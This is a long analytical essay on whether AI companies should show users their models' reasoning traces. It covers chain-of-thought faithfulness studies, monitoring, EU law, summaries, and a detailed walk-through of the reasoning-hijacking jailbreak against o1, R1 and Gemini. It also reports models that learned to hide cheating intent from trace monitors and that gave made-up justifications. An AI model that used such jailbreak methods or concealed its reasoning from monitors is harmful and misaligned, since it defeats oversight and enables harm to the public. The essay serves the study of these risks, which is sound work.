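The best-known evidence is an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1. It worked like this:

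1. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question and added a hint to one of the answers. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, or some fake metadata that contained it.
2. They checked whether the model had really used the hint to choose its answer.
3. In those cases, they counted how often the trace mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. On a more worrying set of prompts, including one that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

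Anthropic then tried to raise this rate by training Claude on hard maths and coding problems, where it would need its reasoning more. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings their reasoning mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. It often contained a made-up justification for the wrong answer instead.

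A reasoning trace with no visible flaws is therefore weak evidence to a user that the answer is sound. If someone pastes in a document with a false claim, the model might adopt the claim and then give a plausible argument that never mentions the document.

An incomplete trace can still expose errors, even if the lack of a visible error doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. If the model writes that a clue refers to a plant when it refers to a river, the reader can correct that mistake without knowing what else influenced the answer.

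Shah and Farquhar go further and argue that the hint results come from tasks where the model didn't need its trace. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything about the hint. On a task that takes a lot of reasoning, it has to use the trace as working memory, so the trace should be informative. Anthropic accepted much of this at the time. It noted that its questions were not hard enough to require the reasoning, and that a model might find it difficult to leave out its real reasons on harder tasks.

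Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make the argument precise by defining a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps. For example, suppose a model could do at most 50 steps in a row, each depending on the last, before it had to write something down. It would then have to write down intermediate results at least nine times to complete a calculation of 500 such steps.

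One of Anthropic's findings seems to conflict with the necessity argument, because the traces were less faithful on average when the questions were harder. But a model given a hint may be more likely to copy the answer, instead of working it out, when the question is hard. The necessity argument applies only when the model has no such shortcut, and users usually can't tell whether it had one. The argument also shows only that the information must be somewhere in the text, as Shah and Farquhar acknowledge, not that people can understand it.

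Later experiments give mixed results. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tests open-weight models, mostly from the Qwen3 family, on questions that come with supporting documents. In eight of twelve combinations of model and question set, removing the trace changed more answers than removing all the documents did. When the researchers wrote a wrong conclusion into the trace, the models gave that conclusion as their answer in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases, even though the full evidence was still provided. The trace therefore influences the answer, and a reader who spots a false conclusion in it has probably found a real problem.

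However, most of that influence came from the trace's last line. For two of the models, keeping only that line gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping the whole trace. The earlier steps may have produced the conclusion, but the model hardly used them when writing its answer.

The counting study is less encouraging for readers. Of its 697 traces that ended in a wrong count, 434 (62%) gave an answer that could not be derived from the visible reasoning. In some, the model described counting without doing any, and in others it confirmed a number that had appeared before the counting began. A careful reader might notice that such an answer doesn't follow, but a quick look wouldn't be enough because several models wrote in the same style whether they were right or wrong.

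Future models may also put less of their reasoning into words. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* warns that some changes in how developers build models could make traces much less useful for oversight. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* quoted a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use one such technique, recurrent depth, to do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. People gain less from reading a model's trace when more of its reasoning happens this way.

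Unfaithful traces, which don't reflect how the model actually reached its answer, weaken the case for showing reasoning, but they also weaken the case for hiding it because they mislead attackers too. To catch a mistake, a user only needs it to appear in the text. If traces often leave out the real reason but still contain visible mistakes, honest users could get more from them than attackers do. Nobody has yet measured how much each group gains from the same model's traces.

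### Who can still read a hidden trace

Much of the safety argument for readable reasoning is about monitoring, which a company can do without showing the traces to users. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan say that people can monitor an AI for scheming and deception through its chain of thought, and that the field must strive to preserve this ability. When OpenAI launched o1, it said in a passage quoted by Willison that it planned to keep the raw traces from users and might one day monitor them for signs that the model was manipulating someone. The automated monitor that found o1's invented rules already worked on hidden traces.

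Hiding the trace therefore disadvantages users and outsiders, but the company can still monitor its own model. According to OpenAI, hiding the trace may even make monitoring easier, because a company that shows its traces has a reason to train them to look presentable.

When a company shows only a summary of a model's reasoning, outsiders lose the ability to check the company's account. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Asimov's Addendum, points out that third parties have few tools to check whether a summary matches the trace behind it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers test how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and publish the results. That would help, but readers would still depend on the company to run the tests properly and report them in full.

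### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't require companies to show users a model's reasoning, though such a duty would settle much of this debate. The Act uses the word "transparency" for several different duties. Under Article 50, a company that provides a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark generated content as artificial in a form that machines can detect.

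Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the models what they can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, Article 55 adds duties such as testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. These duties concern the model as a whole, not the reasoning behind a particular reply.

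Two other provisions come closer. Article 13 requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring or credit scoring, to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when such an organisation relies on a high-risk system for certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation, not the model's developer, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could include a reasoning trace in its explanation, but the Act doesn't require one. Given the results of the hint experiment, the bank also couldn't safely assume that the trace gave the real reason.

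The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Its transparency chapter is mainly a form for documenting the model. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should give independent outside evaluators access to chains of thought, where these exist, as part of monitoring a model after release. This supports the case for giving researchers access, but a company can do so without showing them to the public.

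## The case for summaries and partial display

Companies can show enough of a reasoning trace to help honest users and hold back whatever is dangerous or commercially valuable. Most large AI companies now do this, usually by showing a summary. But the dangerous parts of a trace are often not the commercially valuable ones. A rival company wants to see how the model solved a problem, while an attacker wants to see why it refused a request. A summary that shortens everything evenly may leave out the detail a rival needs but still show an attacker what to change.

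### OpenAI's reasons in 2024

OpenAI set the pattern in September 2024, when it launched o1-preview and hid the raw trace from users. In the explanation Willison quoted, OpenAI said it had weighed factors including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. It argued that monitoring works only if the model is free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company couldn't train the trace to follow its policies or please users. Without that training, the trace may contain things OpenAI wouldn't allow in an answer, and the company didn't want users to see them.

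When OpenAI publicly explained why it hid the trace, its safety concern was leakage, meaning what the trace might contain. It didn't mention diagnosis, where attackers learn from refusals. It may have had that risk in mind too, since companies don't always publish their security reasoning.

Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on o1's reasoning. Training one model on the outputs or traces of another is called distillation, and it can produce a smaller, cheaper model that mimics a more powerful one. Kambhampati suggested another motive to VentureBeat, which he called cynical. He said OpenAI may have realised that people would notice how incoherent the raw text was.

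People who used o1-preview in ChatGPT saw a summary of its reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that developers who used the model through the API got no summary. OpenAI also threatened to ban users who tried to jailbreak o1 into revealing its full reasoning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*.

### From raw traces to summaries

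DeepSeek took the opposite approach when it released R1 in January 2025 and displayed the raw trace. DeepSeek invited developers in its documentation to "view, display, and distill" the reasoning, giving up the commercial protection that OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI responded within weeks, when Kevin Weil, its chief product officer, told Reddit users that it would soon show much more of the model's thinking. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025), Weil said that showing the whole trace "leads to competitive distillation", but that power users wanted it and OpenAI would look for a balance. OpenAI released the fuller summaries for o3-mini on 6 February. A representative told eWeek that the raw trace would stay hidden because it is hard to understand, and neither the representative nor Weil gave jailbreaks as a reason.

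Anthropic showed the raw thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mainly to support trust and research, then switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models in May 2025. According to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, an AWS guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the older model returned its full thinking apart from some redacted blocks, while the newer ones return a summary and send the full thinking only in encrypted form.

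Anthropic wrote in its Claude 4 documentation that summaries give users the full benefits of the model's thinking "while preventing misuse". "Misuse" could refer to jailbreaking, which Anthropic had discussed three months earlier, but it could equally refer to distillation. The first summaries may not have hidden much from attackers. At launch, Anthropic expected to condense only about 5% of thought processes, because the rest were short enough to display in full. A model that quickly decides to refuse probably writes a short trace, which would have been displayed in full.

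Anthropic has since become stricter. It states in its current documentation that no display setting returns the raw trace. On the Claude 5 models and several that came just before them, developers receive a summary only if they ask for one. The main benefit Anthropic cites for this default is that the answer starts to arrive sooner, because the service doesn't have to send the thinking first.

Google restricted access to raw thoughts in stages. In early 2025, it explained in *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* how developers could request the model's thoughts through the API, and advised them to consider how much to show end users because the text can be long. Google later withdrew raw thoughts from the API but left them in AI Studio for developers. In May 2025, it replaced those in AI Studio with summaries.

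Kilpatrick argued in the thread *Massive Regression* that summaries make a better product for ordinary users of the Gemini app. Another Google product manager wrote there that teams sometimes have to weigh "a lot of pros and cons", but did not name any. VentureBeat pointed to concern about distillation as another motive.

xAI followed the same path. In 2025, xAI's *Reasoning* told developers that they could read the thoughts of Grok 3 Mini in the response. The company now calls itself SpaceXSI in its documentation, and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, last updated in November 2026, offers summaries for Grok 4.7 and returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form.

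The table below shows what developers could get through each company's API in late 2026. The companies' own apps may show more or less. The details about OpenAI's summaries come from its guide *Reasoning models*, which was written for the earlier GPT-5.5. The DeepSeek entry comes from its *Thinking Mode*.

| Company | Model | Raw trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Not readable | On request, sometimes only after the customer verifies its identity |
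| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not readable | On request |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not readable | On request |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | Grok 4.7 | Not readable | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | Not needed |

Users don't always get the summaries that the documentation describes. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent collected reports that summaries went missing in July 2026. The maintainers of two other coding tools had seen the same problem and traced it to OpenAI's servers.

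Four of the five companies have therefore settled on summaries. None of them said plainly when making the change that attackers were learning from displayed refusals. If the companies mainly want to stop distillation, they have little reason to check whether a summary still explains a refusal.

### How a service makes a summary

The companies' descriptions differ in detail, but the process runs roughly like this:

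1. The reasoning model writes its raw trace and uses it to produce the answer. It never sees the summary, so the summary can't affect the answer. Kilpatrick called Gemini's summaries "purely cosmetic" for this reason.
2. A model rewrites the trace in a shorter form. Anthropic uses a different model from the one the customer chose. OpenAI's statement about o3-mini refers only to "the model", which could mean the same one.
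3. The service removes unsafe content. In OpenAI's version, the same step translates the text for users who don't write in English, according to TechCrunch.
4. The service sends the summary to the user. It may also send the full trace in encrypted form, so that a developer can return it with the next message and the model can pick up its earlier reasoning.

The encryption also makes it harder to tamper with the model's reasoning. Anthropic's service uses the encrypted copy to check that Claude produced the thinking a developer sends back. When the display is off, the service ignores any text the developer adds to the empty thinking field. This blocks one way to pass off imitated reasoning as the model's own, but an attacker can still paste the imitation into an ordinary message.

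Summaries can be short, like OpenAI's sample about the capital of France, or nearly complete. SpaceXSI's sample, about a projectile fired from a cliff, contains the whole calculation. The model chooses conservation of energy, sets up the equation, gets a squared speed of 1,800, takes the root to reach 42.4 metres per second, and explains why the launch angle doesn't matter. This is enough detail for a student to check every step, but also for a rival to train on. If Grok explained a refusal this fully, an attacker would hardly need the raw trace.

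Honest users may lose some help in telling right answers from wrong ones when a company replaces the raw trace with a summary. In the exam experiment described earlier, the raw trace gave a benefit of 14.8 points on this task and the summary gave 8.8, about 60% as much. However, the experiment was too small to show that the raw trace was better.

Kambhampati told VentureBeat that summaries are likely to be easier to understand, but questioned how well they reflect what the model did. He compared them to his own teaching, where he might solve a new problem with many false starts and then explain it in whatever way best helps the students. The tidy explanation is better for someone learning to solve the problem, but a developer trying to find out where the model went wrong may find the false starts more useful. This fits Google's admission in *Massive Regression* that its summaries fell short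 for debugging.

Filtering is harder when the summary appears while the model is still reasoning, as both Anthropic and Google allow. The service has to decide whether to show each passage before the trace is complete. In the crossword case, the model works out that "viaduct" fits before it considers what "this week's" means. At that point there is no reason to filter out the word, because crossword solutions are harmless unless the competition is still open. A service could avoid this by waiting for the trace to end, but then every user would wait longer to see any reasoning, including the great majority whose requests the model will answer.

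### Harmful content behind a safe answer

The filter is there because a model can write something harmful in its trace and then give a safe answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often this happens with DeepSeek-R1. They gave it harmful requests from four collections and had GPT-4o judge the trace and the answer separately by the same criteria. For most of the collections, text counted as safe if it contained nothing that would help with the request.

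The last column of the table follows from the other two. If 33.2% of answers are safe but only 18.9% of traces are, then at least 14.3% of requests produced both a safe answer and an unsafe trace. That is at least 43% of the safe answers.

| Type of request | Safe answers | Safe traces | Share of safe answers with an unsafe trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against laws or company policies | 51.6% | 48.5% | At least 6% |
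| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% | At least 35% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 49.6% | 38.9% | At least 22% |
| Jailbreak attempts | 33.2% | 18.9% | At least 43% |

A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs showed the same pattern on all four tests.

Zhou and colleagues found two main kinds of case behind these numbers. In the more serious kind, the model works out real help before concluding that it should refuse. On one request about computer intrusion, R1 listed several methods, noted near the end that the activity was illegal, and answered with a one-line apology. In the milder kind, the model identifies the problem early but mentions some relevant general information while looking for a safer way to respond. For example, when asked for ways to get past plagiarism checkers, it considered legitimate paraphrasing.

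The paper doesn't report how many cases fell into each group, so the table probably overstates how much serious harm the traces contained. Some of the numbers are also unreliable. The figure for cyberattacks is based on only about 28 safe answers, and an attack success rate given elsewhere in the paper implies that 26.1% of R1's answers to the jailbreak attempts were safe, not 33.2%.

Filtering only R1's reasoning trace wouldn't have prevented much harm. The model gave unsafe answers to more than 92% of the cyberattack requests, so an attacker could usually read the answer instead. Filtering traces matters more for a model that refuses reliably, because a larger share of its harmful text will be in traces that end in a refusal.

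Leaks of this kind also occur in commercial products. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, tested the public chat services of Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. They report that some models' visible thinking leaked malicious content even when the service had redacted the final output. Running the same filter on the thinking as on the answer would be an obvious fix, but users could still see the reason for a refusal, as in the crossword example.

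### Why companies don't clean up the trace itself

A company could do without summaries and filters by training the model to write presentable traces. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a similar attempt on programming tasks, in which researchers lowered the model's reward whenever a monitor found a plan to cheat in its trace. The model cheated somewhat less, but it learned to hide its intent, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. OpenAI therefore recommends against strong training pressure on traces, and suggests having a separate model summarise or clean them up for users.

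OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A summary lets a company keep a candid trace for its own monitors and still give users something to read.

### More selective ways to hide reasoning

A summary changes the whole trace, including parts that no attacker needs. Companies could instead hide only the safety reasoning, hide the trace only when the model refuses, or show the raw trace only to people they trust. These options differ in what honest users lose and what attackers can still learn.

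Kuo and colleagues recommended hiding only the safety reasoning. Honest users would still see almost all of the reasoning, because solving an equation or planning a program rarely involves discussing safety rules. Attackers would no longer see the model's stated reason for a refusal. They could still imitate most of its reasoning, but not the passages where it decides whether to help.

When a safety system redacts part of Claude's reasoning, Anthropic returns that part in a separate encrypted block, which the model can still use later in the conversation. The same method could be used to hide safety reasoning. It might suit R1 well, because Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 usually refuses only after explicit safety thinking, so a filter would have a definite passage to detect.

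The filter would have to be very accurate, though. Suppose it catches each mention of a rule 95% of the time, and each trace mentions the rule three times. The chance that at least one mention gets through is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. After four refused attempts, with 12 mentions in total, it is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. These figures assume that the filter's mistakes are independent. In practice, it would probably miss similar wording repeatedly, which could make the outcome better or worse.

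An attacker can also learn from the gaps. If the service leaves a separate gap for every concern, an attacker can count them, and in the earlier toy calculation the count alone saved the attacker most of the attempts. The position of a gap could also help, because the visible text just before it may show which part of the request the model was considering. The service would do better to remove the passages without a mark, or to show one standard notice regardless of how many passages it removes or where they were.

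Hiding the reasoning on refused requests is simpler, because the service only has to recognise a refusal. OpenAI's "None" display for o3-mini was close to this. When an attempt fails, attackers can't use the reasoning to work out why or to extract information leaked in it. Everyone who gets an answer can still see how the model reached it.

Users whom the model refuses by mistake lose out. Zhou and colleagues estimated how common this is with 250 harmless questions written to look suspicious. R1 fully refused eight (3.2%) and partly refused another 0.8%, while o3-mini refused 18 (7.2%). Real rates should be lower because ordinary requests look less suspicious, but they vary by subject. o3-mini did worst on questions about the private lives of fictional characters, refusing 36% of them.

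These users may not be able to tell from the visible answer what went wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked the smaller version of R1 about Harry Potter's criminal history, it replied that it had no access to internal company information. A reader would not know from that reply how to rephrase the question, but the trace might have shown the misunderstanding. A company that hides traces on refusals could partly compensate with clearer refusals, but those also help attackers.

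Attackers could get around the rule by asking for something the model allows. For instance, the crossword reader could ask for help with last month's clue. The model would answer, and might reason in the displayed trace that helping is fine because the competition has closed. The attacker would then learn about the restriction on open competitions without triggering a refusal. To prevent this, a company would also have to remove safety reasoning from the traces of successful requests, which again requires an accurate filter.

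Giving access only to selected people avoids the filter altogether. Anthropic took this approach with some Claude 4 customers. VentureBeat suggested that Google might create a developer mode for raw thoughts, and Kilpatrick said Google could explore restoring them to AI Studio. OpenAI may require organisations to verify their identity before they can see even summaries of its latest models' reasoning. Verification also makes a banned account harder to replace, so an attacker who needs many attempts may run out of accounts that show any reasoning.

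Under this arrangement, ordinary users lose the raw trace, and outside researchers need the company's approval to see it. A company might be slow to approve a researcher who plans to publish its model's failures. It would also have to trust customers not to train other models on the traces. It could forbid this by contract, but might find it hard to detect.

How well restricted access works depends on how the attacker uses reasoning traces. Diagnosing failed attempts requires a new trace after each one, so someone without access can't do it. An attacker who imitates traces may need only a few examples, which one approved user could publish for everyone else. Kuo and colleagues found that such examples can also work on another model.

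Companies can also show users text that the model writes for them, separate from its reasoning. Several recent Claude models write progress updates when they work as agents with tools such as a code editor. Anthropic describes an update as a note to the person watching about what the model has just found and what it will do next. Developers can choose a setting that hides the reasoning and shows a summary of each update, usually a sentence or two. In Anthropic's example, a model fixing a failed login test writes that it has found where the program fails to renew an expired token and is editing the file.

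Someone supervising the agent can use these updates to step in before it edits the wrong file. An attacker learns roughly as much from them as from an ordinary reply. Anthropic could presumably also train the updates to be polite and discreet without putting the same pressure on the reasoning. But the user can't check an update against the reasoning behind it, so updates can't replace a reasoning trace for an honest developer trying to work out why the model chose that file.

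## What the hijacking experiments on o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini showed

Kuo and colleagues published the study most often cited for the danger of displayed reasoning in February 2025. They found that OpenAI's o1 refused over 99% of a set of dangerous requests, but gave harmful help in about 95% of attempts once they added text that imitated its reasoning. They drew the material for this text from the reasoning o1 displayed on questions it was willing to answer, so the attack provides little evidence about what attackers learn from refusals.

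### Fifty requests framed as teaching

The team wrote 50 requests covering ten subjects, including financial crime, drugs, cybercrime, terrorism and self-harm. In each, someone who claims to teach police officers, other professionals or students asks how criminals commit a serious crime today. The supposed teacher asks for a full plan with a worked example and makes clear that advice on preventing the crime isn't enough.

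The teaching frame puts the requests close to a boundary in OpenAI's rules, which let a model discuss harmful topics in general terms for education. The model therefore can't refuse because of the subject alone and has to detect that the user wants operational detail. The team also picked requests that o1 refused, to test whether an attack could reverse clear refusals, so o1's very low starting rate is partly a result of this selection.

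In January 2025 the researchers tried each request ten times on o1 and o3-mini, and five times on the more expensive o1-pro. They also tried each request five times on DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They tested o1 and o1-pro on the ChatGPT website, with five paid accounts, because the website has more users than the API and a wider mix of them. They tested o3-mini through the API, using a December 2024 version from OpenAI's early-access programme for safety testers.

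An attempt succeeded if the model supplied the criminal methods. If it only comforted someone who asked about self-harm, or explained how to prevent a crime, the attempt failed. A language model also rated how harmful each reply was from 0 to 5, and failures scored 0.

| Model | Attempts | Success without the attack | Success with the attack | Average harm with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 500 | 0.8% | 94.6% | 4.30 |
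| o1-pro | 250 | 1.2% | 97.6% | 4.57 |
| o3-mini | 500 | 8.4% | 98.0% | 4.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 250 | 79.2% | 96.8% | 4.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 250 | 91.6% | 100% | 4.71 |

The hijacking attack raised the number of successes on o1 from 4 in 500 attempts to 473, which can't be chance. Two other attacks succeeded much less often on the same model. DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction, succeeded 1.0% of the time, and SelfCipher, which pretends that the conversation is in code, succeeded 32.0% of the time.

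The success rates understate the gap between SelfCipher and the hijacking attack, because most of the successful replies SelfCipher got from o1 were fairly mild. Failures score 0, so dividing the average harm by the success rate gives the average harm of the successful replies. This is 0.50 / 0.32, or about 1.6 out of 5, for SelfCipher and 4.30 / 0.946, or about 4.5, for the hijacking attack.

This still doesn't show that the displayed reasoning caused the difference in results. SelfCipher and DeepInception are general methods that an attacker can apply to any request, while Kuo and colleagues prepared separate text for each of their 50 requests. To measure how much the displayed reasoning helped, they would have had to put the same effort into each request without using it.

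### Contradicting the model and imitating it

Kuo and colleagues divide a reasoning trace into two phases. In the justification phase, the model considers whether the request complies with its rules, which is the safety reasoning. In the execution phase, it works on the answer. They write the sequence roughly like this:

*x* → *J*₁ → *J*₂ → … → *E*₁ → *E*₂ → … → *O*

Here *x* is the request, each *J* is a step of justification, each *E* is a step of execution, and *O* is the answer. If the justification ends in a decision to refuse, there is often no execution phase. Real traces can alternate between the two phases, as in the crossword example.

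The team first tried changing the justification, the passages in which o1 said that a request broke its rules. They rewrote these passages to say that the request complied and added them to the request. o1 kept refusing. The paper gives no success rate for this version, so it's unclear how many variations they tried.

They then imitated only the execution, without the justification. For each harmful request, they asked o1 a related question that was harmless enough to answer, collected five to ten sets of the reasoning it displayed, and used these as a model for text about the harmful request. This text was meant to make o1 continue the work without considering whether it should help. The success rates in the table come from this version. When the request also contained the rewritten justification, o1 went back to refusing.

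The part of o1's display that explained the refusal was useless to the attackers, at least in the way they used it, but the part that showed how o1 works on a problem was very useful. I wouldn't conclude that knowing a model's objections never helps, because the attackers contradicted the objection but left whatever had caused it in the request. It's as if the crossword reader still asked about this week's clue and added a note saying that the question was within the rules, when someone who understood the objection would have changed "this week's".

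### Why the imitation might work

The explanation in the paper borrows from information theory. It treats the model as having two goals:

- When it works on a problem, it chooses execution steps *E* that minimise *H*(*E* | *x*), the uncertainty that remains about how to solve the request *x*.
- When it checks for safety, it chooses justification steps *J* that maximise *I*([*x*, *J*]; policy), the mutual information between the request with its justification and the safety policy. Mutual information measures how much one thing tells you about another.

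On this account, a false claim that a request is allowed is simple to check against the model's rules, so the model detects the conflict. Text that imitates the model's own work on the problem is long and complicated to check, and the model's tendency to finish the problem outweighs its tendency to refuse.

Kuo and colleagues call this a useful analogy, not a formal proof, and they didn't measure either quantity. The second formula doesn't work if taken literally, because mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty of either variable. A fixed policy has no uncertainty, so the result is zero whatever the model writes. That leaves an informal guess that o1 examined statements about its rules more carefully than it examined text that looked like work in progress.

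Gemini provided some more direct evidence. When the team asked it the same question five times, it offered between two and four criminal strategies each time. When they inserted the reasoning from a reply with four strategies, the new replies consistently had at least four. Inserting reasoning from a reply that opened with "certainly" made the next five replies open that way too. These are single cases, but they suggest that Gemini treated the inserted reasoning much like an instruction or an example to follow.

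If so, the attack might not need a reasoning model. In *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the published attack text on eight OpenAI models through the API. Three of these models don't reason before they answer, and each refused all 50 requests without the attack. With the attack, the success rate was 88% on GPT-3.5, 92% on GPT-4o and 96% on GPT-4.1.

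GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning stage in which to skip a safety check, so the text must have worked on it in some other way. It may have made the teaching scenario more convincing or looked like a half-written answer. The same text could still have disrupted o1's safety reasoning, as the attack's name implies. But its success on o1 isn't evidence of that on its own, because it works about as well on a model with no safety reasoning to disrupt.

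### How much depended on the display

To attack o1, the attackers needed samples of its displayed reasoning, which they got from successful answers to harmless questions. Kuo and colleagues stress that, with these samples, the attack can work in a single exchange. It hardly used feedback, since the attackers didn't need to see why o1 had refused or revise their text after each failure. In the toy calculation, the attacker used each refusal to decide what to try next.

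The attack also worked on a model that didn't display its reasoning. The o3-mini API showed none, so the team reused the text they had prepared with o1, and it succeeded in 490 of 500 attempts. In their discussion, they describe o3-mini's results as lower than o1's and suggest preparing text for each family of models, but in their own table o3-mini is higher on both success and harm. Since o3-mini was a little easier to jailbreak from the start, this doesn't prove that text prepared with another model works just as well, but nothing here suggests it works worse.

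So hiding one model's reasoning does little against this attack. The study doesn't show whether a company would gain anything by hiding the reasoning of all its models. Testing that would require comparing text based on o1's display with text from another source, such as reasoning that a person made up or reasoning from an open-weight model, whose traces no company can hide. If the other text worked equally well, o1's display would have added nothing. Kuo and colleagues didn't run this comparison. They also never repeated an attack with the display removed, which a later study of an automated attack called AutoRAN did.

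o1 also displayed only a summary of its reasoning, as Kuo and colleagues note. The study's most striking result therefore came from summaries, even though people often cite the study as a reason to replace raw traces with them. OpenAI filtered those summaries, but they still contained enough to imitate.

This also weakens the team's reason for writing samples in o1's "own native style", which was that anything unfamiliar might trigger its defences. They copied the style of the summaries, which may be quite different from o1's hidden reasoning, so a close match to that reasoning was probably not essential.

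Under attack, o1's displayed steps sometimes switched from English to Hebrew, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Tamil. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack had made the safety reasoning unstable, but the switch could also have happened when the service summarized the reasoning for display.

### Two models that mostly complied anyway

The results for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini are much weaker evidence about the effect of displaying reasoning, because both models usually helped without any attack. Someone who made each of the 50 requests five times, without reading any of the reasoning, would have received harmful help from either model at least once on 48 of them (96%).

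The method was different too. For those 48 requests, the team took the reasoning from an attempt that had already succeeded and put it into the request. By then the attacker already had a harmful answer. The rise from 79.2% to 96.8% on R1 therefore mostly measures how reliably an attacker could get such help again. (The average harm rating also rose, from 3.77 to 4.74, so the later answers were somewhat worse.)

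For the two requests that were hard to get past each model, the team used the text they had prepared with o1, and it worked. They then collected the models' reasoning from these successes, reused it, and reached a 100% success rate on those requests. This shows that reasoning imitated from one company's model can work on another's, but the evidence is only two requests per model.

Kuo and colleagues left the safety reasoning in the text they gave R1 and Gemini, which they hadn't done with o1, and this didn't trigger refusals. They suspect that DeepSeek and Google gave safety a lower priority in training, which is plausible given how often the models complied unprompted. But the passages also differed in another way. For o1 the team had turned objections into approvals, while for R1 and Gemini they mostly used the model's own reasoning from attempts in which it had complied, and this may be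 more effective than forged approval.

DeepSeek's service had another weakness, unrelated to its reasoning trace. It often displayed a harmful answer before replacing it with an apology, so a quick user could copy the answer first.

### Would the team's advice have stopped their attack?

Kuo and colleagues advised hiding safety reasoning, and o3-mini's web version began to show "None" for some dangerous requests. Neither measure would have removed the material the researchers used against o1, because they took it from the execution phase of the reasoning on harmless questions. A service following their advice would still display that phase, apart from any mentions of policy.

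The advice would have prevented only their failed attempt, since they had to see o1's objections before they could contradict them. It may still be good advice, because a more careful attacker might have used those objections better.

Another of their recommendations fits the attack better. A service could separate any text that imitates reasoning from the request, judge the request alone, and pass the extra text to the model only if the request was safe. In the crossword case, the service would set aside the reader's imitation of the chatbot's reasoning, be left with a question about this week's prize clue, and refuse.

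The team didn't test this, and it may be hard to do well. A student who pastes in a worked solution and asks where it goes wrong is also sending text that looks like reasoning, and the model needs that text to answer.

The researchers also urged companies not to let competition weaken safety. When they retested o1 in February 2025, it gave harmful help noticeably more often than in January, even without the attack, and the rate changed when they connected through proxy servers in other places. They link the decline in safety to pressure from DeepSeek-R1, but their only evidence is the timing. More importantly for anyone checking the study, the model behind the website was changing while they tested it, so nobody can now repeat the original o1 experiment exactly.

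### The same requests on newer models

Newer models have since replaced all five models in the study, but the requests and some of the attack text are public, and later researchers have used them as a standard test. The closest thing to a replication is the API test by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues. They used a fixed version of o1 and a January 2025 version of o3-mini because the version in the original study was no longer available. Li, Qin and colleagues reported another set of results in *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* in May 2026.

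| Model | Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 96% | 98% |
| o1 | 70% | – |
| o3-mini | 80% | 90% |
| o4-mini | 40% | – |
| o3 | 16% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 96% |

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The original study counted successful attempts, while Li and colleagues counted a request as broken if at least one response to it scored 3 or more out of 5 for harm. This can make a big difference. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success and the attacker made five attempts per request, at least one would succeed for about 92% of requests (1 − 0.6⁵).

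The two tests also used different judges. In the API test, DeepInception and SelfCipher never succeeded on o1 or o3-mini, although SelfCipher had succeeded 32.0% of the time on o1 and 75.4% on o3-mini in the original study. Those successes were mostly mild, so a stricter judge might have counted many of them as failures. OpenAI may also have fixed the weakness between the two tests. Given these differences, the drop for o1 from 94.6% to 70% isn't a reliable measure of improvement in the model.

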